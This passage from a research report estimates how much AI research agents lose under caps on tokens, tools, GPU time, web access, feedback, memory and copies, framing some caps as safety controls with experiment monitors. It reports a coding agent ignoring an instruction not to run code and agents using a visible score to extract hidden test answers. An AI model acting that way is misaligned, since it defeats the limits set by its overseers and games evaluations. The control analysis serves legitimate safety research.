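Retries account for part of the gain from extra tokens. The average score rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam from the first answer to the best one. Reaching 90% of that improvement took three answers on FrontierMath and twelve or thirteen on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens helped more when the model was told whether its answers were right.

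A real cap could cause a smaller loss than these curves suggest. The agents in the study had a large budget, so they had no reason to finish before a smaller one would have run out. An agent told it has 1 million tokens can plan for that limit. In the web-research experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues, giving agents a running count of their remaining tool uses recovered most of the loss from a tight allowance.

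The curves also credit a model with its best answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a worse one. They can therefore never fall, even when longer reasoning leads a model to abandon the right answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it, and did not change on SWE-Bench Pro. A research team that can't check which answer is best would gain less from a long run than the curve implies, so it would also lose less under a cap.

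On some tasks, even the larger budget was too small to show how well models would do with no cap. All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving at their budget of 50 million. For these tasks, measuring against the larger budget understates the loss caused by a cap.

### Why caps hide more of what newer models can do

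Suppose an older model solves 30% of a set of tasks with a small budget and 33% with a large one, while a newer model solves 50% and 70%. Restricting both to the small budget reduces the number of tasks solved by 9% for the older model and 29% for the newer one. These numbers are invented, but McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern on several benchmarks.

Researchers have split progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to do so. If newer models were mainly more efficient, a fixed token cap would matter less every year.

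Most of the progress came from reach and reliability instead. For a FrontierMath problem of average difficulty, the estimated chance that it was within reach rose by 63 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest. For the hacking challenges, it rose by 49 points. Both gains were largest on the harder tasks, which often take more tokens. A tight token cap removes many of those tasks and leaves the easier ones, where older models already do well.

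The newest models were also more efficient on the hacking challenges they could solve, needing about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest. Efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

Once a model starts solving tasks, each tenfold increase in tokens brings a further gain. That gain was larger for newer models on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking challenges, but had little or no relation to release date on the other three benchmarks. Newer models also tended to start solving tasks with fewer tokens, so they keep some of their lead under a tight cap. With only six models on most of the benchmarks, these trends are suggestive at best.

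The research loss measured on last year's model may therefore underestimate the loss on this year's, especially if the work involves long searches. The safety benefit may also grow, because the cap withholds more of the model's ability to do difficult tasks that nobody wants it to do.

### Planning as a way round a limit

A good plan can help an agent do more research on a fixed budget. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) splits a research agent into two parts. A planner writes several possible research plans, and a coding agent carries out one of them and reports the result. The planner then suggests up to three ways to change the plan, and the process repeats. Both parts use tokens from the same budget.

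The system becomes less adventurous as the budget runs down. If $Q(v)$ is the average score of the plans tested so far on branch $v$, and $r$ is the share of the budget that remains, then

$$\text{probability of choosing } v \;\propto\; Q(v)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\min\left(\frac{1}{r},\,10\right)$$

If two branches have average scores of 0.6 and 0.3, the system is twice as likely to choose the first as the second at the start. It is four times as likely with half the budget left, and about a thousand times as likely with a tenth left.

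Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, a simple loop by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes a program, tests it and keeps the change if the score improves. Each system had 1 million tokens for each of six code-optimisation tasks. PrimeScientist made 112 complete attempts and AutoResearch made 158. Both had an average score of 0.436 over repeated searches.

The difference was larger on twelve AI research tasks with a budget of 1.5 million tokens each. PrimeScientist averaged 13 attempts and a score of 0.774, while AutoResearch averaged 27 attempts and a score of 0.702. One task accounts for much of the lead in score. Without it, the average scores are 0.753 and 0.727. These averages come from a single search per task.

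Planning took 38% of PrimeScientist's tokens in the researchers' breakdown, so the system was trading thought for experiments. That is a good trade for a developer who limits the number of experiments but leaves tokens plentiful. Under a tight token cap, the same planning becomes a burden. Yu and colleagues also ran both systems with smaller budgets on three of the tasks:

| Task | System | Score at 250,000 tokens | Score at 1 million | Productivity cost of the smaller budget |
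|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a data store | PrimeScientist | 0.42 | 0.57 | 26% |
| | AutoResearch | 0.52 | 0.54 | 4% |
| Speeding up attention, a core step in language models | PrimeScientist | 0.30 | 0.27 | −11% |
| | AutoResearch | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Speeding up SHA-256, a cryptographic function | PrimeScientist | 0.02 | 0.20 | 90% |
| | AutoResearch | 0.02 | 0.18 | 89% |

PrimeScientist had no advantage at 250,000 tokens, and at 500,000 it trailed on all three tasks. One round of planning uses between 100,000 and 300,000 tokens, so it can use up the smallest budget.

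The table also shows that an average loss can be misleading. After the same fourfold cut, AutoResearch lost almost nothing on two tasks but 89% on the SHA-256 task. That figure is very uncertain because scores on this task vary greatly from one search to the next. But both systems made their large gain on it between 500,000 and 750,000 tokens, which suggests that a good solution needs a minimum amount of work. A developer whose cap is just below such a minimum loses far more than one whose cap is just above it.

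### Are ordinary budgets already too small?

*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a 2026 post by Joel Becker and a colleague at METR, argues that researchers commonly give their models too few tokens. The post considers a budget adequate if it lets the model continue until its score stops improving, or until it has cost more than a person doing the same task. If researchers routinely give models less than this, most published baselines already contain a hidden restriction.

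The main example is RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. When METR built it, the best models included OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's staff thought the tasks were far beyond such models and expected extra computation to stop helping quickly, but scores kept rising as they allowed more attempts.

RE-Bench is now mostly of historical interest. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's run logs, lists success rates of 1% for o1-preview, 8% for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 62% for Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6. At 97%, more tokens can barely raise the success rate, and a restricted model could lose a good deal of ability before its success rate fell.

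Becker's post gives three more examples:

- PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a language model, but some stop after two to four hours on average, and longer runs tend to score higher.
- PaperBench asks agents to reproduce published research. People scored about twice as high as the best agent, but had four times as long.
- WeirdML's tasks might take a person a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, while agents spend at most a few dollars on each run.

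These examples show that agents often get less than people do, but not how much the agents would gain from getting more. On PostTrainBench, for instance, longer runs may score higher because better models both work longer and do better work.

The AI Security Institute's curves test the argument more directly and support it on two of the Institute's five main benchmarks. Typical budgets understate scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam by almost 12 points each. HealthBench scores barely rose with a budget hundreds of times larger. Scores on the two programming benchmarks rose little beyond the largest budgets already in use, although some published tests of both use much smaller budgets.

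More tokens can also fail to help because the agent has stopped producing new ideas. When models on FrontierMath got no feedback on whether their answers were right, only 6% of attempts used the whole token budget. The rest ended because the model kept giving the same answer. On TerminalBench, 34% of attempts used the whole budget, which fits the finding that scores there were still rising. A better scaffold might stop an agent from repeating itself, so this limit comes partly from the set-up rather than the model.

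TasteVal's forced-thinking scaffold comes closest to testing the claim that agents stop thinking too soon. The scaffold kept the same model working when the model would otherwise have waited, and the estimated gain was 38%. This is weak support for the claim because the interval around the estimate includes zero gain.

On RE-Bench, the score from a single attempt leveled off over time, but scores rose when METR took the best of many separate attempts. Picking the best attempt was easy because the agents could see their scores. In research without a visible score, extra attempts help less unless someone can tell which one succeeded.

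The evidence supports saying "many" benchmarks, but not "most". The choice of baseline can still greatly change the measured effect of a restriction. An experimenter who treated the usual 1 million tokens on FrontierMath as unrestricted would conclude that a cap at that level has no effect. Compared with a budget of 10 million tokens, the same cap lowers the score by about 19%. The simplest safeguard is to raise the unrestricted model's budget until its score stops improving, and only then impose the limit.

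### The exchange rate between thinking and training

Comparing a limit on reasoning with the use of a model trained with less compute requires knowing how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates from published benchmark results that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude).

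The example behind that figure implies a somewhat lower rate. To reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models with a tenth of the training needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,300), or about 1.2 orders of magnitude more. Models with less training are also often smaller and use less computation per token, so the true gap in computation may be narrower. An earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Ruiloba Portilla cites, puts the gap at 10 to 100 times.

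In reverse, these rates suggest that cutting a model's tokens by a factor of ten is like using a model with five to seven times less training, which is within the range of three to ten that Ord cites. This is a rough guide to the effect of a cap, and it applies only below the point where more tokens stop improving scores. Ruiloba Portilla found such a point in every period studied, and the runs with the most tokens often did not score highest. A cap above that point does not lower scores, and using more tokens beyond it does not make up for less training. The point has generally risen over time, so a budget that was ample for older models may restrict newer ones.

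These estimates compare many models, which also differ in age, design and training data. A cleaner comparison uses two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The larger model was trained with about nine times as much computation. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose about five times as much per extra token as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. A token cap is therefore likely to reduce performance most when a strong model is doing hard technical work, which is where a developer has most reason to prefer it to a weaker one.

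## Limits on tools, experiments and feedback

Besides its own reasoning, a research agent relies on what it learns from running code, training models, reading papers and seeing how its work scores. A developer can cut off any of these without changing the token budget. How much research is lost depends heavily on whether the agent can get the same information another way.

### Running code

An agent that can't run code can't train a model, analyse data or test its own programs. It can still read code and reason about it, or have someone else run it.

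TasteVal's Researcher must leave all the code to the Coder. To test whether this lowers a model's performance, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do everything itself on the same eight tasks, with the same 40 GPU-hours. Its compute multiplier was 0.84 when it worked through the Coder and 0.80 when it worked alone. The 95% interval for the ratio of the first multiplier to the second runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could have lowered the multiplier by 31% or raised it by 67%. Model fees averaged $101 a run for the single agent and $190 for the split, which also includes fees for the Coder and the monitors.

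The agent working alone launched about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often. It was also slightly more likely to build on apparent improvements that were only noise. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the lone agent ran at maximum effort and the Coder ran at a lower setting.

These results don't show that an agent can do research without code, because the split only moved the coding tools to another agent, and the system as a whole could still do everything it could do before. But every experiment now passes through a written description, which a monitor can reject before any code runs. In a trial on 30 descriptions, the monitor's decisions all matched the researchers' own. A developer who trusts an older model more than a new one could give the older model the tools and let the new one direct it. TasteVal suggests that little research might be lost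 this way if the older model is a good programmer, though the loss could be much larger if it is a weak one.

The best evidence on what happens when an ability is actually removed comes from bug fixing. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 200 real software bugs and changed only how much code they could run. The five settings ranged from no test runs to unlimited ones, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The two commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, fixed 69.75% of the bugs with unlimited runs and 68.5% with none, a relative loss of about 2%, which is well within noise. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens and about half as much time when it couldn't run code.

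The ban was partly an instruction, and Claude Code sometimes ignored it. It still got about 0.4 useful test results per bug, compared with about 5 when unrestricted. When the researchers blocked the commands outright on 100 of the bugs, it fixed 63 instead of 67, a loss of 6%. That difference is also within noise, but a developer should still measure a restriction in the form that will be enforced.

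Running code helped so little because the agents often didn't need it or were misled by it. The commercial agents finished more than half of the cases in a single edit. When they failed, their fix had usually passed the tests they chose to run, so they had no reason to try again. The models might also have seen some of these public bugs in training. But at most 24% of an agent's fixes were identical with and without the ability to run code, so reciting memorized fixes probably doesn't explain most of the result.

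I would not carry the 2% over to research.

A programmer can often diagnose a bug by reading the code, but researchers do a training run to get a number that nobody knows yet. Even in formal mathematics, where all the necessary information is in the text, the Lean agent described earlier lost 40% of its output without its compiler. No published experiment appears to completely remove code execution from an agent doing machine-learning research, perhaps because the agent would have nothing to submit on most benchmarks.

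*YouRA* comes closest to testing a limit on tools. One of its four ablations removes MCP, a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools. All four ablations did the least damage on Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the three models tested, so a stronger model seems to make up for part of what is removed.

The reverse restriction, which removes every tool except code execution, may limit an agent very little. An agent that can run code can also use it to search files, and to fetch web pages if its machine is online. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes research in which agents write code instead of calling separate tools, sometimes using far fewer tokens.

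### GPU time for experiments

An agent with capped GPU time can think of any number of experiments but run only some of them. Choosing better experiments can make up for part of the cap. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 means it typically needs about 17 GPU-hours to match what the best human expert achieves in 40.

Jaffe and Sherburn checked how smaller budgets would affect their results by cutting off every run after the fact, at points from 5 to 40 GPU-hours. The ranking of models barely changed, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at cutoffs of 10 hours or more. This doesn't show that a cap leaves research progress unaffected, because the multiplier compares a model with human experts whose runs were cut at the same point. A cap that halved everyone's progress could leave the multiplier unchanged.

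Late improvements give a better idea of what a cap removes. After 30 GPU-hours, 43% of runs by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 improved their result, compared with 21% of runs by the much older GPT-5. A 30-hour cap would therefore have prevented later improvements about twice as often for Fable 5.1. But the agents were planning for 40 hours, and might have worked differently if they had known they had only 30.

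*AIRA2* (2026), a research agent from Meta that runs experiments on several GPUs at once, was tested on MLE-bench, a set of past data-science competitions from the site Kaggle. It beat an average of 81.5% of human entrants after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. Cutting the time by two-thirds thus lowers the final score by about 2%. Measured in time, the loss is far larger, because the agent needed up to 48 more hours to gain the last 1.6 points.

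Agents could also waste less of the GPU time they have. The human experts in TasteVal usually tested one change per experiment and cancelled about five experiments per run. Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and cancelled fewer than one experiment per run, typically because of a bug. It also rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, which the human experts did at the start of their strongest runs.

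### Predicting results instead of running experiments

Good forecasts can replace some experiments, but current models are far from able to predict every result.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much each of 269 ideas would change the score on eight Kaggle tasks, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. Its forecasts had an $R^2$ of 0.49 with the outcomes, meaning that forecasts and outcomes shared about half their variation.

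Under a simple model with normally distributed outcomes, $R^2$ also shows how much a forecaster helps an agent that can afford to run only one idea:

$$\frac{\text{expected gain from the top-ranked idea}}{\text{expected gain from the best idea}}=\sqrt{R^2}$$

Both gains are relative to the average idea, so Opus 5.5's first choice would capture about 70% of the available gain. At low reasoning effort its $R^2$ was 0.35, and its first choice would capture 59%. A developer who limits reasoning along with GPU time therefore makes the model worse at choosing ideas, a skill that would have reduced the research lost to the GPU limit.

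Past results help more than extra thinking does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had Opus 5 rank proposed changes to a small language model's training. The correlation between its ranking and the true one was 0.61 at low effort and 0.65 at maximum effort. With records of earlier experiments, it reached 0.89 at low effort. The researchers then simulated a longer project of eight rounds, in each of which the model saw 16 new ideas and could run three. Starting with 244 records from the same setting raised the best final gain by 15.8%, and records from other settings raised it by 11.6%. But running the experiments behind the study's full collection of 2,653 records took about 172,000 GPU-hours.

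Forecasts have also saved GPU time inside working agents. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a forecasting model that picks the most promising candidates before the agent runs them. The agent then matched its earlier 24-hour result in about 15 hours, and its final score rose from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the forecaster run its own small pilot experiments raised the score to 0.729, so even a little experimenting improved on reasoning alone.

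Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, compared forecasting the results of code with running it. Given two solutions to a task, the best model they tested picked the better one 61.5% of the time. Running both and comparing their scores on validation data picked the better one only 72.2% of the time, because those scores are an imperfect guide to the final test. Guessing gets 50%, so the forecasts improved on chance by about half as much as running the code did, and took seconds instead of hours. With five solutions to choose from, the model found the best one 31% of the time.

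A forecaster that uses less compute can screen more ideas. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model for this, and it uses at least 13 times less GPU time per forecast than much larger general models. Researchers can also start a training run and stop it early if the forecast is poor. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests forecasts of this kind on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming the run's score will stay where it is. The best method scored 0.68 on pre-training and fine-tuning. But no method scored above 0.13 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, so early stopping would save much less there.

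Forecasts are weakest on large changes, which matter most. Every model in Bansal and colleagues' study underestimated them, and even Opus 5.5 predicted only about 60% of their true size. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 on one and 0.39 on another. An agent can use forecasts to decide which experiments to run first, but it still has to run them to find out whether the ideas work.

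### Web access

Without the web, an agent can't search for papers, look up documentation or download models and datasets. A developer can replace much of this with a saved library, and the model also learned a good deal of the literature in training.

Research agents depend on published work. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions in TasteVal by how original they were. The model classified none as inventing a new component. Among runs with a compute multiplier of at least 0.5, most submissions combined several published methods, as did 72% of the human experts' submissions. These results don't show how often the models needed to look those methods up.

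There is little evidence on the effect of removing web search. Chen and colleagues' agents did no worse without the internet when given a literature review prepared in advance, but that was a single run. No other published ablation seems to remove only web search from an agent doing machine-learning research. In the web-research experiment described earlier, the loss was about 12% when agents could use their search and browsing tools a tenth as often, but the questions were chosen because their answers are online.

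Leaked answers can also distort a web ablation. On a public benchmark, an agent with live access may find the solution online, and blocking the web would then look like a large loss of research ability. *PACE* (2026), which presents a mathematics research agent, uses a sensible design to address this. It compares no web, the live web and a frozen collection of papers that excludes versions released after a cutoff date, with the system, tasks and scoring held fixed. The difference between no web and the frozen collection measures the value of the literature, and any further gain from the live web includes the effect of any leaked answers.

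### Seeing a score

An agent can use a score to see which of its ideas worked. Without a score, it has to build its own test or judge the work by reasoning about it.

In the TasteVal experiment described earlier, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the validation data, and told the agent that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. This cut Opus 5.0's compute multiplier by about 51% and the older Opus 4.5's by about 60%, from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the interval for the share of its multiplier that Opus 4.5 kept runs from 13% to 110%. Still, both models fell by similar amounts, and a loss of about half is the best available estimate.

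Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. Limits interact here too, because Opus 5.0 found its substitute for the score online. A developer who both withheld the score and blocked the web might lose more than the sum of the two separate losses.

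McFadyen and colleagues tested a narrower restriction by withholding feedback in half of their attempts. In those attempts, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, not whether it was correct or, on HealthBench, how well it scored. The table shows the success rate after repeated answers as a multiple of the success rate on the first answer. Feedback can't affect the first answer, so the ratio between the multiples with and without feedback roughly measures the productivity lost by removing it.

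| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback | Productivity cost | Significant effect on success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.39 | 2.03 | 32% | Yes |
| HealthBench | 1.35 | 1.45 | 7% | No |
| TerminalBench | 1.15 | 1.23 | 7% | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.24 | 1.30 | 5% | Yes |
| FrontierMath | 1.10 | 1.13 | 3% | No |

Most of these losses are far smaller than TasteVal's. One likely reason is that the models still knew what a correct answer was, whereas TasteVal's agents had to guess what the score measured. The models could also run code to check their work on the programming and mathematics benchmarks. Feedback helped them most on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools.

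The loss can also appear as extra work. On TerminalBench, models with feedback needed at most five answers to get 90% of the benefit of repeated answers, while those without it needed up to 14. The figures without feedback use each model's best answer, so a team that had to choose an answer unaided would lose more than the table shows.

An agent can replace some outside feedback by checking its own work. *PACE* reports that the human graders' score on one set of tests fell from 6 to 2 when the module that rechecks a proof after each revision was removed. The drop is large but comes from a small comparison.

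Feedback can raise an agent's measured performance without improving its research. A model that learns whether each answer is right can keep guessing, and Wen and colleagues' agents used their score to extract the hidden test answers. When a developer withholds a score, some of the measured loss may therefore come from preventing guessing or cheating, which the developer doesn't want anyway. Separating that from lost research requires a final test that the agent could not query in either condition.

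## Limits on memory and on the number of copies

A research project can be too long to fit in a model's context window, so an agent relies on records of its earlier work. A developer can restrict those records or the number of copies of the agent that run at the same time. Agents often work fairly well with a small context window if their files and notes are kept. The loss from running fewer copies is harder to estimate, because most published figures assume that someone can tell which copy got the right answer.

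### Four kinds of memory

The **context window** is the amount of text a model can read at one time. When an agent's history outgrows the window, the scaffold has to shorten it. If the scaffold deletes the oldest text, the agent may lose the record of why it gave up on an approach and try that approach again.

Many scaffolds use **compaction**, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the older text in the agent's context. The agent keeps the outline of its work but loses any detail the summary omits, such as the exact settings of a failed run.

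**Project notes** are files stored outside the context window, including code, experiment logs and lists of failed ideas. The agent can reread them after a compaction or in a new session. If a developer deletes them between sessions, the agent has to start the project over.

**Memory between projects** holds skills and lessons from earlier work. Without it, an agent can still finish its current project, but it has to rediscover the same tricks on the next one.

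A smaller context window may do little harm by itself. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn capped the window at 200,000 tokens, and in preliminary tests the cap made no difference to models that can handle far more. The agents could keep notes and reread every experiment report, so they could look up most of what no longer fit in the window.

An agent can even do worse when it rereads its whole history. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, tested a controller that assigns tasks to other agents and keeps only a short account of progress, which it rewrites as results arrive. It can retrieve the full results from storage. A comparison agent had the same workers and the same budget of model calls but reread its whole history before each decision. On the longest runs, that history passed a million characters, while the controller's account stayed in the thousands or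 tens of thousands on the same kind of task. At the largest budgets, the controller scored higher in all 12 pairings of model and benchmark, by about 4 points on average. The controller also planned its decisions in separate stages, so its higher scores may not be due to the shorter memory.

### What a summary loses

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested compaction directly in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved three times out of three. They interrupted a successful run partway through and had a model compress the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then had to finish from the summary, using no more actions than the original run had needed from that point.

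The agent succeeded 56.7% of the time on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% of the time with the best of them, Claude Opus 5. If it would otherwise have solved every task, the productivity loss is 43% on average and 32% with the best summaries.

Those losses are probably larger than an ordinary compaction would cause. An agent that solved a task three times might still fail on a fourth attempt even with its memory intact, and the strict action limit left no room to recover lost information. The programming histories averaged under 9,000 tokens, which no current scaffold would need to compress. However, a project lasting days would go through many compactions, and the benchmark tests only one.

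The programming tasks also show how much of an agent's memory is in its files. The researchers compared the agent's performance when it had a summary and its half-finished code, only the code, or neither.

| Point of interruption | Summary and code | Code only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

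Late in a programming task, losing the summary reduced the number of successes by 16%, while losing both the summary and the code reduced it by 82%. Early in a task, the summary didn't help. Web research showed the opposite trend to programming, with success falling from 52.9% to 34.6% as the interruption came later. The evidence the agent had found was mostly in the conversation, so later interruptions erased more of it.

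In machine-learning research, code and results are usually in files, but the reason for dropping an idea may exist only in the conversation unless the agent writes it down. A developer who plans to restrict the context window can reduce the loss by making the agent keep a log.

If a summary omits something, the agent often repeats the work until its budget runs out. If it presents a tentative finding as settled, the agent may stop early with a wrong answer. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work at the command line, describes a severe case of omission. A mismatch in length settings made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail, leaving agents with a short fragment of their history. They redid finished work, took 30 turns on average instead of 22, and ran out of time more often. Even if they had completed just as many tasks, the extra turns would have reduced tasks completed per turn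 by about 27%.

### Memory in research agents

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents five machine-learning problems from award-winning 2025 papers, along with each paper's data, scoring code and baseline methods, but withheld its solution. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted each problem three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model fees per attempt. Its score averaged 0.394, where 1 means matching the paper's result. Only one of the 15 attempts beat the baseline.

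The agent's progress flattened after about nine hours. As its context window filled, it made more faulty tool calls, invented facts and lost track of what it had tried. Summaries often dropped important details, and tool outputs filled the window with irrelevant text.

The researchers then changed the conditions to find out what was holding the agent back:

- They resumed the best attempt on each problem with another 12 hours and $10. Results didn't improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries.
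- They told the agent the main idea of the withheld solution. The average score was 0.533, which is better than a typical attempt but still well below the paper's results, so the agent's main difficulty was probably carrying out ideas rather than having them.
- They gave it a tool for running several experiments at once. The average score fell to 0.132. On one problem the agent started three jobs, saw empty logs, assumed they had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

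None of these changes isolates the effect of memory. The agent may have plateaued at nine hours because it lost track of its work or because it ran out of good ideas. In TasteVal, GPT-5 found fewer late improvements than Fable 5.1 did, so current agents may plateau later than GPT-5.

A better record of past experiments seems to help. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites a notebook after every experiment and can look up old code and results in a complete log. The paper compares it with evolutionary systems, which generate new programs from a few selected earlier ones and can leave out the rest of the history. On 49 open-ended computer-science problems at matched cost, the notebook agent scored 16% higher than the best of these systems with one model and 21% higher with another. Replacing the notebook with the narrower memory would therefore lower the score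 by 14% to 17%. It would also raise the cost of reaching a given score, because the notebook agent passed the final score of one rival, AdaEvolve, for 30% less money with the first model and 49% less with the second. Some of the advantage may come from other differences in how the systems search.

The loss can be larger when each session of a task depends on the last. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test called MemoryArena, in which agents with an active memory system completed over 80% of such tasks. Agents with only a long context window completed about 45%, a relative loss of roughly 44%.

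Evidence on memory between projects is mixed. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, reports that removing lessons from earlier sessions cut success from 45% to 25% on 40 tasks. That is also a 44% loss, but phone tasks have far more in common with each other than research problems do, because they reuse the same menus and buttons. *EverMine*'s agents did almost as well without their saved skills. In the simulated project by Wang, Liu and colleagues, losing the experiment records from other settings would reduce the final gain by about 10%. Those records may have helped more than saved skills did because they contained measured results that a model could not easily work out.

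Memory experiments are easy to get wrong. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes an agent whose saved records were never read, so both versions in every earlier comparison had run without memory. The switch for turning memory off also changed where the agent got its evidence, and the version with memory had always run first, on a system that became about 3.5 times slower over several days. The version without memory gave up 20 times and the version with memory gave up once, but the researchers could not tell from the logs whether memory or run order was responsible. Chance variation could move a score by 0.09 to 0.10, more than any improvement they had been ready to report.

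An experimenter can rule out an effect of order by alternating which version runs first.

### Independent copies

A developer can run extra copies separately and keep the best result, or run them as a team that shares findings. A limit on copies affects the two arrangements differently, because separate attempts depend on identifying the best result and teams depend on good communication.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten independent attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The last column below is the loss from allowing only one copy but letting it use all the tokens.

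| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Loss from allowing one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | 36% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | 31% |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 9% |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 4% |

Splitting the budget helped most on question answering, where a new attempt needs few tokens to get started. On the other three benchmarks, each copy must use many tokens exploring files or testing code before it makes progress. Ten attempts began to outperform one at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below those budgets, a developer who allowed only one copy would lose nothing by this measure.

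On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting one long attempt into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This trend comes from only six models, but it suggests that a limit on copies may reduce research less as models get better at using a long run. On several of the same benchmarks, newer models lose more from a token cap, so a developer choosing between the two limits might prefer to restrict copies.

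### Picking the winner

These figures assume a perfect judge. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$ and ten attempts, that is 89%. A team that picked one of the ten at random would still be right only 20% of the time. Dahal and colleagues express the general case as a product:

$$\Pr(\text{submit a correct answer}) = \Pr(\text{find one}) \times \Pr(\text{submit it, once found})$$

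The table gives only the first factor for the ten attempts. For ten attempts to match the single attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, a judge would have to choose a correct answer in at least 69% of the cases where one existed. On FrontierMath, the figure is 96%. The single attempt's score is also raised somewhat, because McFadyen and colleagues credit it with the best of its repeated answers.

Judging answers is easy if a program can check them, and often hard otherwise. Dahal and colleagues asked agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate their confidence in their own olympiad proofs. When a correct proof was compared with an incorrect one, the correct one got the higher rating only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A controller reviewing the same kind of work ranked the correct proof higher 88% of the time. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model that picked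 the best answer also recovered much of the gap on some benchmarks.

In research tasks, a visible score can show which of several attempts is best. In *ResearchGym*, the best of three attempts averaged 0.763, compared with 0.394 for a typical attempt, so allowing one attempt instead of three would lose 48% of the score. The three attempts used three times the budget of one, so these figures don't show how they would compare with one longer attempt on the same budget. But extending the best attempts brought no improvement, which suggests that fresh starts were the better use of the budget for that agent.

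In their best-of-$k$ test, Jaffe and Sherburn launch up to three runs of a model on each of six tasks, keep the run with the best validation score, and measure its compute multiplier on the hidden test data. This avoids assuming a perfect judge, because a run that wins by luck on the validation data gets no credit for that luck. They plot the multiplier against the cost of all the runs, including the discarded ones, so a developer can compare the benefit of extra runs to that of more thinking in a single run.

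Their results also show that models don't always choose their best submission, even when they can see the scores. The weakest and strongest models usually chose submissions close to the best they had made in a run, while those in between did substantially worse. One of them, OpenAI's o3, sometimes chose submissions whose validation scores poorly predicted their final test scores.

### Diminishing returns to copies

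Ten copies seldom do ten times as much research as one. A common way to describe this is

$$\text{output} \propto N^{\lambda}, \qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and a smaller $\lambda$ means faster diminishing returns. Cutting the number from $N$ to $M$ then gives

$$\text{productivity cost} = 1-\left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\lambda}$$

With an exponent of 0.5, going from 100 copies to 25 halves output, because the square root of a quarter is a half. The answer changes a great deal with the exponent:

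| Exponent | Loss from 100 copies to 25 | Loss from 100 copies to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 97% |
| 1 (no diminishing returns) | 75% | 99% |

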